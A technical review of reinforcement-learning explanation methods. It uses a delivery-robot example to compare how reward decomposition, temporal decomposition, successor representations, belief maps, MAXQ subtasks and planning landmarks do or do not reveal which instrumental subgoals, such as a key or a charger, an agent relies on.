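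Simulated walking robots often receive a reward of this sort for staying upright. Five of the eight tasks that MacGlashan and colleagues used include a constant bonus for staying "healthy". *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compares bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for a two-legged walker, leaving the bonus out of the final test scores. A bonus of 1 worked best by a wide margin. Without a bonus, the walker had too much difficulty discovering how to walk. When the bonus was too large, the walker learned to balance but never stepped forward. A moderate reward for a means can help an agent learn, but the agent may then pursue the means at the expense of the task.

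*Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) rewards subgoals deliberately. It uses a planner to list intermediate goals during training, rewards the agent for reaching each one, and gives the critic a component for each goal. The method had the best average success rate across five simulated movement tasks. It rewards each goal only once, which would stop the robot from going back and forth to the key. But a single reward of 2 would still be enough to make the robot fetch the key even when the door is already open.

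Potential-based reward shaping adds rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state a number called its potential, Φ, and every step from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If the key state has a potential of 2 and all other states have 0, the robot receives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for reaching the key and loses 2 on the next step. Discounted to A, that loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the two cancel. A component for this bonus would therefore be 0 at A whether or not the robot fetched the key. In general, the component equals −Φ(s), provided that the potential is 0 when a run ends. Designers would learn nothing about the agent from it, because it depends only on the potential they chose.

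Serris and colleagues also found that this kind of shaping encouraged early failure in practice. They set the potential to minus the number of goals remaining, so when an agent fell over with five goals left, the potential jumped from −5 to 0 and the agent immediately received a reward of 5. In theory this makes no difference to the best policy, because the discounted shaping total is the same for every complete run from a given start. But agents learned badly in the tasks where a fall ended the run.

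### Predicting the means without paying for it

A designer can also keep a component for the key but give it zero weight in the total. The critic then predicts visits to the key, and the reward stays the same. Each row marked "weight 0" below counts 1 for reaching the thing it names. The last row is for a sign the robot has no use for, on the wall beside the key.

| Component | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
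| Parcel | 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Sample | 1 | 3.645 | 3.645 |
| Key | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Charger | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sign beside the key | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total value | | 11.745 | 11.745 |

The extra components distinguish A from B by showing that the robot will pass a key in one case and a charger in the other. But the key and the sign have the same value, although the robot needs the key and ignores the sign. The key at A and the charger at B also have the same value, although losing the charger would be much worse. The components predict how much of each thing the agent will encounter, not how much of the agent's value depends on it.

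In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) raise the related objection that predictions about an agent's future may not explain its choices, because the agent may not use them. They therefore make the agent calculate its action values from the predictions. One network predicts features that people can understand, such as fuel use or a safe landing, and a second combines the predictions into a single value. Splitting the reward by type is a special case in which the features are the reward terms and the second network only adds the predictions together.

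This ensures that the predictions affect the agent's choices, but it still would not measure how much the robot needs the key. If the robot always fetches a key before delivering a parcel, the two predictions rise and fall together, and the second network could compute the same total from the key prediction, the parcel prediction or a mixture of both.

Predictions with zero weight can be useful in other ways. In *VADAR*, Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on long tasks using a critic with a component for each subgoal. Predicting the intermediate subgoals improved learning even when the policy used only the values for the final goal. They hypothesize that the extra predictions improve the internal representation that all the components share. Adding a component with zero weight to a neural network can therefore change what the agent learns to do without changing the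 reward.

### A missing label

The argument proves that the components of a split critic need not contain any label for the means behind their values, but it does not cover everything inside the critic. A neural network that works from camera images may have to recognize the key to predict the parcel, so its internal calculations may represent the key in some form.

The missing label is also not evidence of terminalized value. Every number at A and B is correct, and the robot there may want the key or the charge only for what it leads to. If the robot kept valuing the key after the parcels stopped, the leftover value could remain in the parcel component, still labelled with the reward that originally produced it.

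## Splitting value by when and where reward arrives

The robot picks up the key on every run from A, so the information missing from a split critic is available during training, but the critic's update discards it. One remedy is to record more about the future while the agent learns. Yau and colleagues argue that this is the only way, because a designer cannot infer from the final values what the agent expected to happen. The record can cover when rewards will arrive, which states the agent will visit, or both.

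### A separate value for each future step

An ordinary critic adds together the rewards it predicts for all future steps. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduced Temporal Reward Decomposition, which separates them by when they arrive. The critic has N + 1 outputs for each action. The first N each predict the discounted reward on one future step, and the last predicts the discounted total of all later rewards. Like the components of a split critic, the outputs add up to the ordinary value.

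Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 each, or up to a chest worth 4. With a discount of 0.95, an ordinary critic gives 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up, so the two routes look similar. The separate predictions are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for down, and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for up.

The critic learns these lists by bootstrapping. Let v₁(s) be the discounted reward expected on the first step after state s, v₂(s) the reward on the second, and so on up to vₙ(s), with v₊(s) for everything later. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives r, each estimate moves towards its own target:

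- v₁(s) towards r
- v₂(s) towards γv₁(s′)
- v₃(s) towards γv₂(s′), and so on
- v₊(s) towards γ[vₙ(s′) + v₊(s′)]

A reward two steps away from s is one step away from s′, so the list shifts along by one place and is multiplied by the discount. The robot's list at the key, with four separate steps, is 0, 9, 4.05, 0 and 0. Shifting it and multiplying by 0.9 gives 0, 0, 8.1, 3.645 and 0 at A. Each entry needs its own training target. When Towers and colleagues trained only the sum of the outputs, the entries did not converge to the right rewards, presumably because many lists have the same sum.

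The researchers tested the method on three Atari games. They used trained agents as teachers for new agents with the longer output. The new agents learned first from a million stored steps and then from four million steps of play.

| Game | Original agent | Agent with separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These scores are for 25 separate steps and a single training seed, so the gains may be luck, but the longer output clearly did no great harm. Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, partly because of the time spent consulting the teacher. Towers and colleagues had expected longer lists to need more training, and were surprised that performance didn't drop as they lengthened them.

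The lists show when the agent expects rewards, which a single value does not. In one Space Invaders position, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which is roughly how often it can shoot an alien. Rewards in these games were either zero or a fixed amount, so each prediction, with the discount removed, is also a probability. The agent was confident about the first two rewards, but its predictions for the third and fourth were spread over several steps. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the lists for firing and for waiting each had one early spike that the other lacked. After that the lists matched, so waiting would only have delayed the reward.

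One of their demonstrations comes closer to identifying a means to reward. In Breakout, the player earns points by hitting bricks with a ball, and the ball itself earns nothing. A saliency map for the reward one step ahead highlighted the ball, and a map for the reward 40 steps ahead put more weight on the bricks. The ball has no entry in the list of rewards, and its importance shows up here because the researchers examined how the network used the image.

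Each additional step needs another output. A designer can use fewer outputs by grouping steps, for example by covering 30 steps with six groups of five, but then loses the exact timing within each group.

For the delivery robot, the method settles one question that reward terms left open. A 10% risk of breaking down on the way to the key reduces the parcel and sample components by exactly as much as a delay of one step. Separate steps distinguish the two:

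| Situation | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, usual route | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 3.645 | 0 |
| A, 10% risk of breakdown | 0 | 0 | 7.29 | 3.2805 | 0 |
| A, one extra step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.29 | 3.2805 |
| B, usual route | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 3.645 | 0 |

But the rows for A and B are identical. Towers and colleagues suggest combining their method with reward terms, which would not help here because the parcel arrives on the third step and the sample on the fourth from either start. The update now takes a list of numbers from the next state instead of one, but they are all amounts of reward, and neither the key nor the charger earns any.

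### Counting visits to future states

A critic can instead keep track of where the agent goes. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing each state by the states that tend to follow it, so that an agent would treat two states as similar if they lead to similar places. He called this description the successor representation. It is a visit map, a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each future state, with later visits counting for less:

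M(s, x) = average of [1 if the next state is x + γ if the state after that is x + γ² if the one after that is x + …]

Multiplying each entry by the reward for entering that state, and adding up the results, gives the value:

V(s) = sum over all x of M(s, x) × R(x)

From A, the robot reaches the key, door, parcel and sample on the next four steps, in that order, so the entries are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729.

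| Future state | Visits from A | Visits from B | Reward | Value at A | Value at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| door | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| charger | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hall | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| parcel | 0.81 | 0.81 | 10 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| sample | 0.729 | 0.729 | 5 | 3.645 | 3.645 |
| Total | | | | 11.745 | 11.745 |

The visit columns distinguish A from B, which neither reward terms nor timing could do. The agent learns the map by the same kind of bootstrapping as before. After a step from s to s′, every entry changes as follows:

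M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + α[(1 if s′ is x, otherwise 0) + γM(s′, x) − M(s, x)]

This update writes a 1 into the entry for s′, which an ordinary critic's update does not do. Later updates pass that 1 back along the route, multiplying it by the discount each time, and this is how A gets an entry that identifies the key.

The map depends on how the agent behaves. In an example maze from *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), the entry for a neighbouring cell is 5.97 when the agent moves at random, because it keeps wandering back there. When the agent takes the shortest route to the goal, the same cell's entry is 1 and cells off the route have entries of 0.

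Storing visits separately from rewards also changes how values go out of date. When both of the robot's rewards stopped, the ordinary critic kept A at 11.745 for two more runs. With a visit map, A's value drops to 0 as soon as the agent corrects its list of rewards. Carvalho and colleagues point out that a change in the environment's layout is harder to adjust to. If the key stopped opening the door, the map at A would keep predicting a parcel, and A's value would stay too high, until updates from new experience reached A.

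### What the map gives the key credit for

The key's row in the table ends in zero because its entry of 1 is multiplied by a reward of 0. The map therefore assigns all of A's value to the parcel and the sample. This correctly describes where reward arrives. A designer can see from it which places the robot will visit, but not how much each place contributes to later rewards.

As with the zero-weight components, the size of an entry does not show whether the robot needs the state. The hall's entry is 0.9, the same as the door's, and would still be 0.9 if another corridor led to the parcel just as quickly.

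Adding reward terms makes the picture more detailed without changing this. Yau and colleagues note that value can be split by future state and by reward term at once. Each cell of the resulting table is the number of discounted visits to a state, multiplied by what one reward term pays there. Suppose that every step also costs the robot 1 in fuel:

| Future state from A | Parcel | Sample | Fuel | Total |
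|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| door | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| parcel | 8.1 | 0 | −0.81 | 7.29 |
| sample | 0 | 3.645 | −0.729 | 2.916 |
| Total | 8.1 | 3.645 | −3.439 | 8.306 |

The bottom row contains the components of a split critic, and the rows above show where each component comes from. The key now has a negative total because the robot spends fuel to reach it and collects nothing there. A designer who read the last column as a ranking of what the robot wants would conclude that the robot prefers to avoid the key.

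### Recovering the route afterwards

Yau and colleagues wanted to explain an agent's actions by what it expects to happen next. They first tried to show that nobody can extract these expectations from a trained critic. In their example, an agent chooses between two first moves. Each leads to a state with two further moves, one of which earns 2 and the other 1. Both first moves therefore have a value of 2, and the starting state's value of 2 is consistent with either route. Their theorem states that whenever a task has several best policies, nobody can tell from the values which future the agent expects.

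The proof doesn't support their broader conclusion that no method applied after training could produce such explanations. If a task has only one best policy, someone with the full table of action values and a model of the environment can follow the best action from state to state and read off the route. Simulating the trained agent also gives a route, and the theorem covers only what can be inferred from the values. But the ambiguity can arise without ties. The robot has a single best route from A and another from B, and the values at the two states still match.

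A simulation can also give a misleading account of the critic. It shows what the agent will do now, which may differ from the experience that produced its values. Yau and colleagues therefore build a visit map, which they call a belief map, in step with the critic. Whenever the critic updates the value of taking action a in state s, the map makes the matching change:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

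Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action that currently has the highest critic value in s′. The step size and next action are the same as in the critic's update.

This makes the map agree with the critic at every stage of learning, including the stages when the critic is wrong. The proof is by induction. Suppose that, before an update, multiplying the map by the rewards gives the critic's value for every state and action. Doing the same with the updated entry gives

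(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a*)]

which is exactly the critic's new value. If the map and the critic both start at zero, they agree at the beginning and so after every update. The proof requires a separate entry for each state and action, and a reward that depends only on the two.

The robot's first four runs show the agreement. These are the entries for A, with α at 1 and visits counted from the next state as before:

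| After run | key | door | parcel | sample | Critic's value for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 11.745 |

After the third run, the critic's 8.1 is too low. The map shows why, because the future it describes ends at the parcel.

### Belief maps in three test tasks

The most useful result came from blackjack. Yau and colleagues trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of stored games. The second agent stopped taking cards too early. Its belief map showed that it overestimated how often another card would take it over 21, so the error came from what it had learned to expect. When the well-trained agent held 10 against a dealer's 7, its map showed it taking cards until it reached a high total, with a peak at 20 because so many cards count as 10. Because the result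 of a blackjack hand depends partly on chance, the researchers adapted the method by adding four final states, for going bust, winning, drawing and losing, so that each state had a fixed reward.

In Cartpole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The researchers grouped the task's continuous measurements into 162 combinations, and the belief map did not match a simulation of what happened next. They think the mismatch arises because the simulation always runs the same way from the same start, while the agent receives only a rough version of that start and has to allow for several possible futures.

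In Taxi, an agent drives to a passenger and then to a destination. At first, the maps overlaid several possible routes, including the outward and return journeys, but they narrowed to the shortest path as the taxi got closer. Comparing the maps for the best and second-best actions in one position showed two equally good routes, which is the situation in the theorem.

All three tasks are small. A network's random starting weights break the first step of the proof, so the agreement is no longer exact, although the researchers found that network versions still gave informative maps. The network for Taxi also needed an output for each of 500 states. Yau and colleagues say the method suits problems small enough for a table. Towers and colleagues raised the same objection four years later, writing that nobody had shown that splitting by state scales to complex environments. Yau and colleagues propose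 predicting human concepts instead of states. A chess program could then explain a move by predicting that it will lead to a pinned knight, which is a means in the ordinary sense.

### What compression leaves out

Researchers had already developed smaller versions of the visit map for other purposes. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents to reuse what they had learned when the rewards changed. They replaced the list of states with a list of features, which are properties that many states can share. Successor features are the discounted totals of those properties that the agent can expect to meet:

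ψ(s) = average of [φ(next state) + γφ(the state after that) + …]

The symbol φ stands for a state's list of feature values. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, the value is a sum of the entries of ψ with the same weights. When each state has its own feature, ψ is the full visit map.

How much a designer can learn about means depends on which features are kept. Barreto and colleagues observe that when only a few transitions earn reward, there is no point in having more features than rewarded transitions. The robot has two rewarded transitions, one into the parcel state and one into the sample state. Two features are therefore enough to calculate every value exactly, and they come to 0.81 and 0.729 at both A and B. Multiplying them by 10 and 5 gives the same components as the split critic. The most compact set of features for predicting value therefore leaves out the key.

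Features that a network learns for itself can also omit the key. Carvalho and colleagues explain that researchers typically train such features to predict the reward. That objective does not favour features that represent an unrewarded key. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) also trains the network on rare rewards more often than they occur, but does not do the same for rarely visited subgoals. Some other methods train features from which the network can reconstruct the state, and these are more likely to retain a visible key.

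Features chosen by hand have gaps too. In one of Carvalho and colleagues' examples, a kitchen robot has features for apples, milk, forks and knives. Its successor features for opening the fridge predict apples and milk but not the open door, because nobody made the open door a feature.

A means is often a condition that holds in many states, such as having the key in hand, so the successor measure suits it better than single states do. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this measure as the discounted probability of reaching a chosen set of states, which could be every state in which the robot holds the key.

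General value functions can express any question of this type. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) defines one by four choices: a way of acting, a quantity to add up, a rule for when to stop, and a final amount to add at that point. To predict how many more moves a game will last, for example, the designer adds up 1 per move and nothing at the end. Horde learns many such predictions in parallel on a mobile robot, each with its own small learner. The predictions can be about ways of acting other than the robot's own. A visit map is a set of general value functions, one for each state. The zero-weight components for the key, the charger and the sign were also general value functions.

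These functions can predict very specific things, such as whether the robot will be holding the key when it reaches the door, but the designer has to think of each prediction first. If nobody suspects that a key matters, none of the predictions will be about it.

### Predicting events step by step

Visit maps lose the timing that Towers and colleagues recovered. An entry of 0.9 may mean a guaranteed visit on the second step or a 90% chance of a visit on the first. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) predict the chance of named events on each future step, which keeps both timing and probability.

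The obvious way to learn such predictions is to follow the agent and note what happens after five steps, after six, and so on. A trained agent seldom takes the actions it considers worse, so this would provide little data for comparing its choice with the alternatives. Ruggeri and colleagues instead learn the discounted total of an outcome over the next h steps, for every h up to a limit. Each total bootstraps from a shorter one:

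Fₕ(s, a) moves towards o + γFₕ₋₁(s′, a′)

Here o is 1 if the event has just happened and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action the policy under study would take next. The difference between Fₕ and Fₕ₋₁, with the discount removed, is the probability of the event on step h. The researchers proved that these totals converge for critics that store separate entries, under much the same conditions as drQ.

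If the events cover everything that can happen, never overlap, and each have a fixed reward, multiplying each event's probability at a step by its reward and adding the products gives the expected reward for that step. The individual products split the expected reward by event and by time, and the split can also follow the reward terms.

The test was a version of Taxi with fuel and traffic. The taxi earns 10 for picking up the passenger and 20 for dropping them off. It loses 1 for each move and 100 for running out of fuel. One move in ten fails because of traffic but still uses fuel. The researchers trained predictors for six events (drop-off, pick-up, refuelling, failure, traffic and moving) over 30 steps.

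Refuelling earns the taxi no positive reward, so it is a means, and this method's charts show it by name. With 10 units of fuel, the agent predicted that it would pick up the passenger on step 4 or 5 and finish around step 9 or 10, with a small chance of refuelling if it met traffic early. With 9 units, it predicted that it would refuel between steps 4 and 12 and reach the passenger no earlier than step 18. Comparing the two charts shows the fuel level at which the agent changes its plan. In another position, the agent chose to drive south and finish quickly rather than go east to refuel first, despite a roughly 50% chance of running out of fuel. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that a designer could use such charts to adjust the penalty for failure.

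The charts have the same limits as the visit map. They give a probability for both traffic and refuelling, although traffic hinders the taxi and refuelling helps it. When the researchers convert events into rewards, the pick-up and drop-off receive the positive rewards, and refuelling is among the negative ones. Most of the evidence that fuel matters comes from comparing two starting fuel levels, and to make that comparison a designer has to know which quantity to vary.

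Ruggeri and colleagues checked the predictions against exact probabilities for states from 10,000 episodes, and repeated the check ten times. Mean squared errors were below 0.0006 for every event, so a typical error was two or three percentage points at most. They conclude that the explanations are reliable. The largest single errors, though, ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 depending on the event for actions the agent chose, and reached 0.78 for actions it rejected. A designer can trust the overall pattern, but an individual chart could be badly wrong, particularly in a comparison with an action the agent never takes.

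Saulières's survey lists more methods that explain an action by the states it leads to (16) than methods that use expected rewards (ten). It also includes a method that explains a recommendation by the later actions it makes possible, for example that taking one university course will allow a student to take two others. This comes closer than a visit count to describing a means, because it shows why the first step helps with the later ones.

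*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (October 2026) describes a method that moves the reward itself. A large AI model reads a finished run and draws a graph of which earlier events explain each outcome. A program then passes reward back along the graph to those events, and the agent learns its values from the altered rewards. If the graph includes the key as a reason for the robot's delivery, part of the parcel's reward of 10 moves to the step where the robot got the key. The share depends on the run. If the door was already open, a good explanation would leave the key out, whereas a fixed bonus would still reward getting it. With this method, the critic's numbers include credit for the key, but the judgement that it deserved any comes from the model that drew the graph.

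## Splitting value by the subgoals it passes through

A visit map shows that the robot will pick up the key, but it assigns the key no value because picking it up earns no reward. A designer can instead name the key as a subgoal in advance and have the critic record the expected value that the robot collects after reaching it, but the designer then has to decide which subgoals to name.

### The value that lies beyond the key

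Take one component, V꜀, and one named means, m. Suppose that the agent first enters m after T steps. Cutting the return at that moment gives

G꜀(t) = [R꜀(t+1) + γR꜀(t+2) + … + γᵀ⁻¹R꜀(t+T)] + γᵀG꜀(t+T)

The bracket contains the rewards up to and including the step into m. The last term is the discounted return from m onwards, and on average that return is the component's value for the state in which the agent arrives. So

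V꜀(s) = average of [discounted rewards up to arrival] + average of [γᵀV꜀(state on arrival)]

This is the first-passage identity, and its second part is the through-value of m. On runs that never reach m, the first part covers the whole run and the second is 0. The identity holds for any fixed policy if what happens after m depends only on the state there, not on how the agent reached it.

For the robot at A, the identity gives:

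| Named means | Steps to reach it | Parcel value before arrival | Parcel through-value | Sample through-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.9 × 4.05 = 3.645 |
| door | 2 | 0 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | 0.81 × 4.5 = 3.645 |
| charger | never | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |

At B, the charger has a parcel through-value of 8.1 and the key has 0, so these labels distinguish the two starting states.

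The through-values of different means don't add up to the component. The key and the door each have a parcel through-value of 8.1, but the parcel component at A is also 8.1, not 16.2. Adding the through-values counts the parcel twice, because the robot passes both the key and the door on its way to it. A designer could make the figures add up by crediting each reward to the last named means before it, which would give the door 8.1 and the key nothing. Crediting the first named means would do the reverse, and there is no basis in the robot's values for choosing between the two rules.

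For a single subgoal, the parts of the split add up to the total, and sometimes only part of the value passes through the subgoal. If the first step from A took the robot to the key half the time and straight to an open door otherwise, the parcel component would be 0.5 × 8.1 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.55, of which 4.05 would pass through the key and 4.5 would not.

A critic can learn a through-value U by bootstrapping. After a step from s to s′, U(s) moves towards γV꜀(s′) if s′ is the named means and towards γU(s′) if it is not. U is another general value function, which adds up no reward along the way, stops at the key, and takes the parcel component's value there as its final value. The critic needs a separate U for each pair of a means and a reward term.

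Through-values can't be used to tell whether a condition that already holds is useful. The robot at A is already switched on, so T is 0 and the through-value of being switched on is the whole 11.745. If the robot happens to be blue, being blue also has a through-value of 11.745.

### Subtasks that carry their own values

Some agents have built-in labels for instrumental subgoals. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000), the programmer divides a task into subtasks, each of which ends when the agent reaches its subgoal. For example, a taxi's whole task, called Root, uses the subtasks Get (fetch the passenger) and Put (deliver the passenger). Both use Navigate, which uses single moves such as North.

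If the agent is working on task i in state s and starts subtask a, the value of that choice has two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the reward the agent expects while it carries out a. C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the reward it expects from then until it finishes i:

C(i, s, a) = average of [γᴺQ(i, s′, a′)]

Here N is the number of steps that a takes, s′ is the state in which it ends, and a′ is the subtask that the agent starts next. If a has subtasks, V(a, s) can be split in the same way. If a is a single move, V(a, s) is the expected reward on that step. Dietterich derives these equations by splitting the return when the subtask ends, much as the first-passage identity splits it when the agent reaches a means.

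In one example, the taxi is one square from its passenger. Every action costs 1, and delivering the passenger earns 20. The taxi needs ten actions (one move, the pick-up, seven more moves and the drop-off), so without discounting the starting state is worth 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ stores this as four numbers:

| Stored number | Covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V(North) | the move to the passenger's square | −1 |
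| C(Navigate, North) | the rest of the drive to the passenger | 0 |
| C(Get, Navigate) | the pick-up | −1 |
| C(Root, Get) | the delivery, 20 − 8 | 12 |
| Total | | 10 |

The four numbers add up because each covers a different stretch of time. The last is the expected value after the taxi collects its passenger, and the critic stores it under the name of the subtask that got the passenger into the taxi.

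The delivery robot could have a subtask for fetching the key and another for charging. At A, C(Root, fetch key) would be 0.9 × 13.05 = 11.745, and at B, C(Root, charge) would be the same. Unlike an ordinary critic, MAXQ keeps the names, because its update changes an entry for a particular subtask:

C(i, s, a) ← (1 − α)C(i, s, a) + αγᴺV(i, s′)

The hierarchy that provides these labels also constrains what the agent does. In another of Dietterich's examples, a robot has to leave a room that has two doors and reach a goal in the next room. If the first subtask is to leave the room, the robot learns to use the nearest door, even from places where the other door would get it to the goal sooner. Within that subtask, leaving the room is an end in itself. The programmer can correct this by giving each exit a pseudo-reward, which guides the learning of the subtask but does not count towards the values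 in the table. The right pseudo-rewards here are −2 for one exit and −6 for the other. These are the values of the rest of the route from each exit, so the programmer would have to know or guess them before the robot has learned them.

A MAXQ label therefore describes an agent that someone built to pursue the labeled subgoal, so we can't use it to find which subgoals an agent without a hierarchy has learned to rely on.

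### Reward terms with a stated subgoal

In *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022) combined subgoals with a split critic. Their agent moves around a 12-metre-square arena in steps of 0.25 m. It must visit a target on the left and one on the right, in either order, while avoiding an obstacle that mainly affects the way to the left. The reward has two terms. At each step, the navigation term subtracts 10 plus the agent's distance from each target it has not yet visited, and the obstacle term penalizes being close to the obstacle.

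The researchers first trained an agent without a hierarchy, using drQ, until it succeeded every time. They then placed it in the exact centre of the arena with both targets still to visit. Its value for going east was slightly higher than for going west, and its obstacle values were very low. These components could not show which target the agent was heading for. The obvious reading is that it was going to the target on the right and would not meet the obstacle, but it might have been taking one step away from the obstacle before turning left.

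When the researchers edited the state to mark the right-hand target as visited, the obstacle values rose noticeably. The agent was in the same position but now had only the left-hand target to visit, so the components evidently depended on where it would go next. Even after the edit, the researchers could not tell from the values why the agent preferred south to north or west.

Their second agent had two levels. The upper level chose a waypoint from an 11 × 11 grid, and the lower level drove there. The lower level had its own navigation and obstacle components and took the waypoint as an input. Each component was therefore a value for a known subgoal. Rietz and colleagues compared two situations that differed only in the waypoint. In the first, the obstacle was in the way, and the best action was south, mainly because it avoided the obstacle penalty. In the second, the best action was east.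 The obstacle value of going east was ten times as large in the first situation as in the second, although the step led to the same position in both.

The comparison shows convincingly that the same component value can need a different interpretation when the subgoal changes, but it is weaker evidence that stating the subgoal helps people. Rietz and colleagues themselves judged the explanations, on one simple task, and called a user study the most important future work. They also designed the hierarchy and the reward terms by hand. The upper level learned to choose waypoints that the lower level could reach within ten steps, or 2.5 m, so a waypoint shows the agent's next stop rather than its whole route.

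Rietz and colleagues' warning about values applies to every kind of split critic. The agent's success rate levelled off at almost 100%, but its obstacle values for six sample states kept changing drastically long afterwards. A designer could reasonably have stopped training at any time in that period, and the explanation would have varied greatly with the timing. A low obstacle value is also ambiguous, because the agent may have learned to avoid the obstacle perfectly or may not yet have learned about the penalty. They conclude that value functions are "poor candidates for explanations", and they do not present subgoals as a solution.

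Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, later trained a robot arm whose actions are whole grasps rather than small movements, so each action specifies which object the robot will pick up. In one scene, a blue cube had values of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, while a red cube had 0.017 and 0.745. The robot chose the blue cube because of its higher colour value. The subgoal can always be read from the chosen action, but only for the next grasp.

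### Facts that every successful plan needs

People also chose the subgoals for h-DQN, a well-known earlier agent on which Rietz and colleagues based theirs. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) reports that experts marked on-screen objects such as keys and doors for h-DQN in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Programs that plan from an explicit description of a task can find some subgoals themselves by looking for landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every successful plan.

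Finding every landmark is as hard as planning itself. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, therefore use a procedure that finds only some of them:

1. Start with the facts that make up the goal.
2. For each fact on the list, find the actions that could achieve it earliest.
3. If all those actions require some other fact, add that fact to the list. Repeat until nothing new appears.
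4. Test each fact by removing every action that achieves it. If a simplified version of the task then has no solution, the fact is a landmark. Otherwise, drop it.

The last step is necessary because the second step is based only on the earliest actions. Suppose someone can drive from town A to town D through E, or by a longer road through B and C. The earliest way to reach D is from E, so E goes on the list. The last step removes E, because D is still reachable without it.

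The last step simplifies the task by assuming that actions never undo anything. This makes the test fast, and every fact that passes is a true landmark, but the test misses some true landmarks. For example, if a robot starts with a full battery and has to recharge on the way, the test would miss the recharging stop because the battery never runs down in the simplified task.

The charger is a landmark for the delivery robot at B, since the robot can't deliver anything without it. The key is not a landmark at A, because the robot can take the detour, so a list of landmarks would leave out the key even though the robot uses it on every run and loses time without it.

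Recent methods find more landmarks by learning from earlier problems. *Revisiting Landmarks* (2025) learns them from previous plans. The generator in *From domain-landmark graph learning to problem-landmark graph generation* (2025) found more true landmarks than two standard methods in all but one type of problem. It gives up the guarantee that every suggestion is a landmark, but more than 90% were correct in 9 of 11 types of problem.

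*Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (Chan, Roberts and Nau, 2025) extends landmarks to tasks that involve chance. It replaces each uncertain action with one certain action for each possible outcome, and shows that any landmark of the new task is also a landmark of the original. The planner estimates values by simulating possible futures. It keeps one set of action values for reaching each landmark and another for reaching the final goal, and chooses actions by a weighted average of the two. It also estimates how well the agent will do at the final goal if it goes for a particular landmark first. Of the three estimates, this is the closest to a through-value, because it measures progress towards the final goal and is labelled with the landmark.

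The planner did significantly better than the same method without landmarks on 25 of 29 problems with no dead ends, but on only 11 of 29 problems from domains with dead ends. In the worst case, a car had a 50% chance of a flat tyre on every move, and the quickest way to the first landmark led away from the safe route. With 1,000 simulations per decision, the planner without landmarks always reached the goal. Giving landmarks any weight cut the success rate to between 11% and 41%. Every successful route in such a problem passes through the landmark, but an agent can also reach the landmark in a way that ruins its chances of reaching the goal.

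### Finding bottlenecks from experience

In reinforcement learning, the nearest equivalent of a landmark is a bottleneck. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, define it strictly, as a state that the agent must visit on every path to the goal. To test whether a state is a bottleneck, they give the goal a small reward and the state a much larger penalty. If the best policy still has a positive value from the start, the agent can reach the goal without visiting the state, so the state is not a bottleneck.

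Suppose that delivering the parcel gives a reward of 1 and touching the key gives a reward of −100. The robot at A can take the detour, which is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, so the key is not a bottleneck. If touching the charger gives the −100 instead, the robot at B can do no better than avoid the charger and earn 0, so the charger is a bottleneck.

The split depends on the map used to choose the subgoals. In an example from Tulli and colleagues, a tourist asks for a route to a museum and assumes that every route must cross the river and the city centre, but the agent knows about the metro. A designer who lists bottlenecks from their own map may likewise include subgoals the agent doesn't need and omit ones it relies on.

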